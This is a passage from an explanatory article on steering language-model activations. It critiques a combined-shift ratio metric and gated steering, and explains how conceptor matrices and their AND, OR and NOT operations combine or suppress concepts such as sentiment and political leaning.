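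"When Two Safety-Relevant Concepts Can Be Steered Independently in Language Models" divides the length of the combined shift by the sum of the individual shifts' lengths, and interprets values closer to 1 as less cancellation. The ratio was 0.74 for constant strengths and 0.79 for jointly trained gates. But the ratio also depends on how equal the shifts are in strength. Two orthogonal shifts never cancel, yet their ratio is 0.71 if they are equally strong and 0.79 if one is three times as strong as the other. The small rise could therefore be due entirely to the gates making the strengths less equal.

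This gives developers a better compromise, but they lose separate controls. The right setting for the language gate depends on the behaviour it is paired with, so changing one attribute requires gates trained for the new combination. The sequential version preserves more of the separation because the first gate's parameters stay the same, and it loses only 4.2 points. The first gate's output can still change, because the second vector alters the gate's input activations at earlier layers.

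### Combining subspaces with logical operations

The other methods assign each concept a single direction at any given activation. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, instead use a matrix that covers all the directions in which activations related to a concept vary. If R is the average of xxᵀ over those activations, the conceptor is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

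Multiplying by C keeps a fraction s/(s + α⁻²) of the component along a direction in which the activations have mean squared size s. With α = 10, a direction with s = 0.09 keeps 90 percent, and one with s = 0.01 keeps half. A conceptor therefore works like gradual ablation, most strongly weakening the directions in which the activations are smallest. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compute the conceptor from examples of both ends of a scale, such as positive and negative sentiment.

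Conceptors can be combined without going back to the original activations:

NOT A = I − A

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

A OR B = NOT (NOT A AND NOT B)

Suppose two conceptors, A and B, share the same axes. Along two of these axes, A keeps 0.9 and 0.1 of the components, while B keeps 0.9 and 0.8. A AND B then keeps 0.82 and 0.10, mainly preserving the direction that both concepts use. A OR B keeps 0.95 and 0.80, so it also preserves the direction that only B uses. Both operations replace two interventions with a single joint one that is the same in either order, which avoids the order effect of applying one ablation after another.

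AND keeps only the directions that two concepts' subspaces share, so it leaves almost nothing if the model represents the concepts in separate subspaces. The logical names can therefore mislead a developer who wants an answer to be both truthful and brief into choosing AND. OR preserves both subspaces, but Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested AND and the combination AND NOT, which keeps one concept while suppressing another.

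The overlap between two concepts is the average squared cosine between their ten main directions, which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. Sentiment and political leaning overlapped by about 0.19, too little for a meaningful AND. Views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights overlapped by about 0.50, and for this pair AND was informative. Even 0.19 may overstate how much sentiment and political leaning share, because the formula does not subtract the average activation. That average is probably one of the ten main directions for any set of texts and would contribute about 0.10 by itself.

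In tests on sentiment, political leaning and depression, conceptors matched or beat additive steering at layers where the concepts had several dimensions. Conceptors produced degenerate text in 13 percent of outputs, compared with 58 percent for additive steering. This shows that they do less general damage, but it doesn't show that two concepts can be set separately. In a geometric check by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, applying NOT to sentiment preserved at least 80 percent of the structure for political leaning and depression, which were not targeted. That is promising for removing one concept without disturbing another, but later layers could still mix them. It also depends on low overlap between the concepts. AND, the operation designed to combine two concepts, needs high overlap, so it works best on concepts that are not independent.
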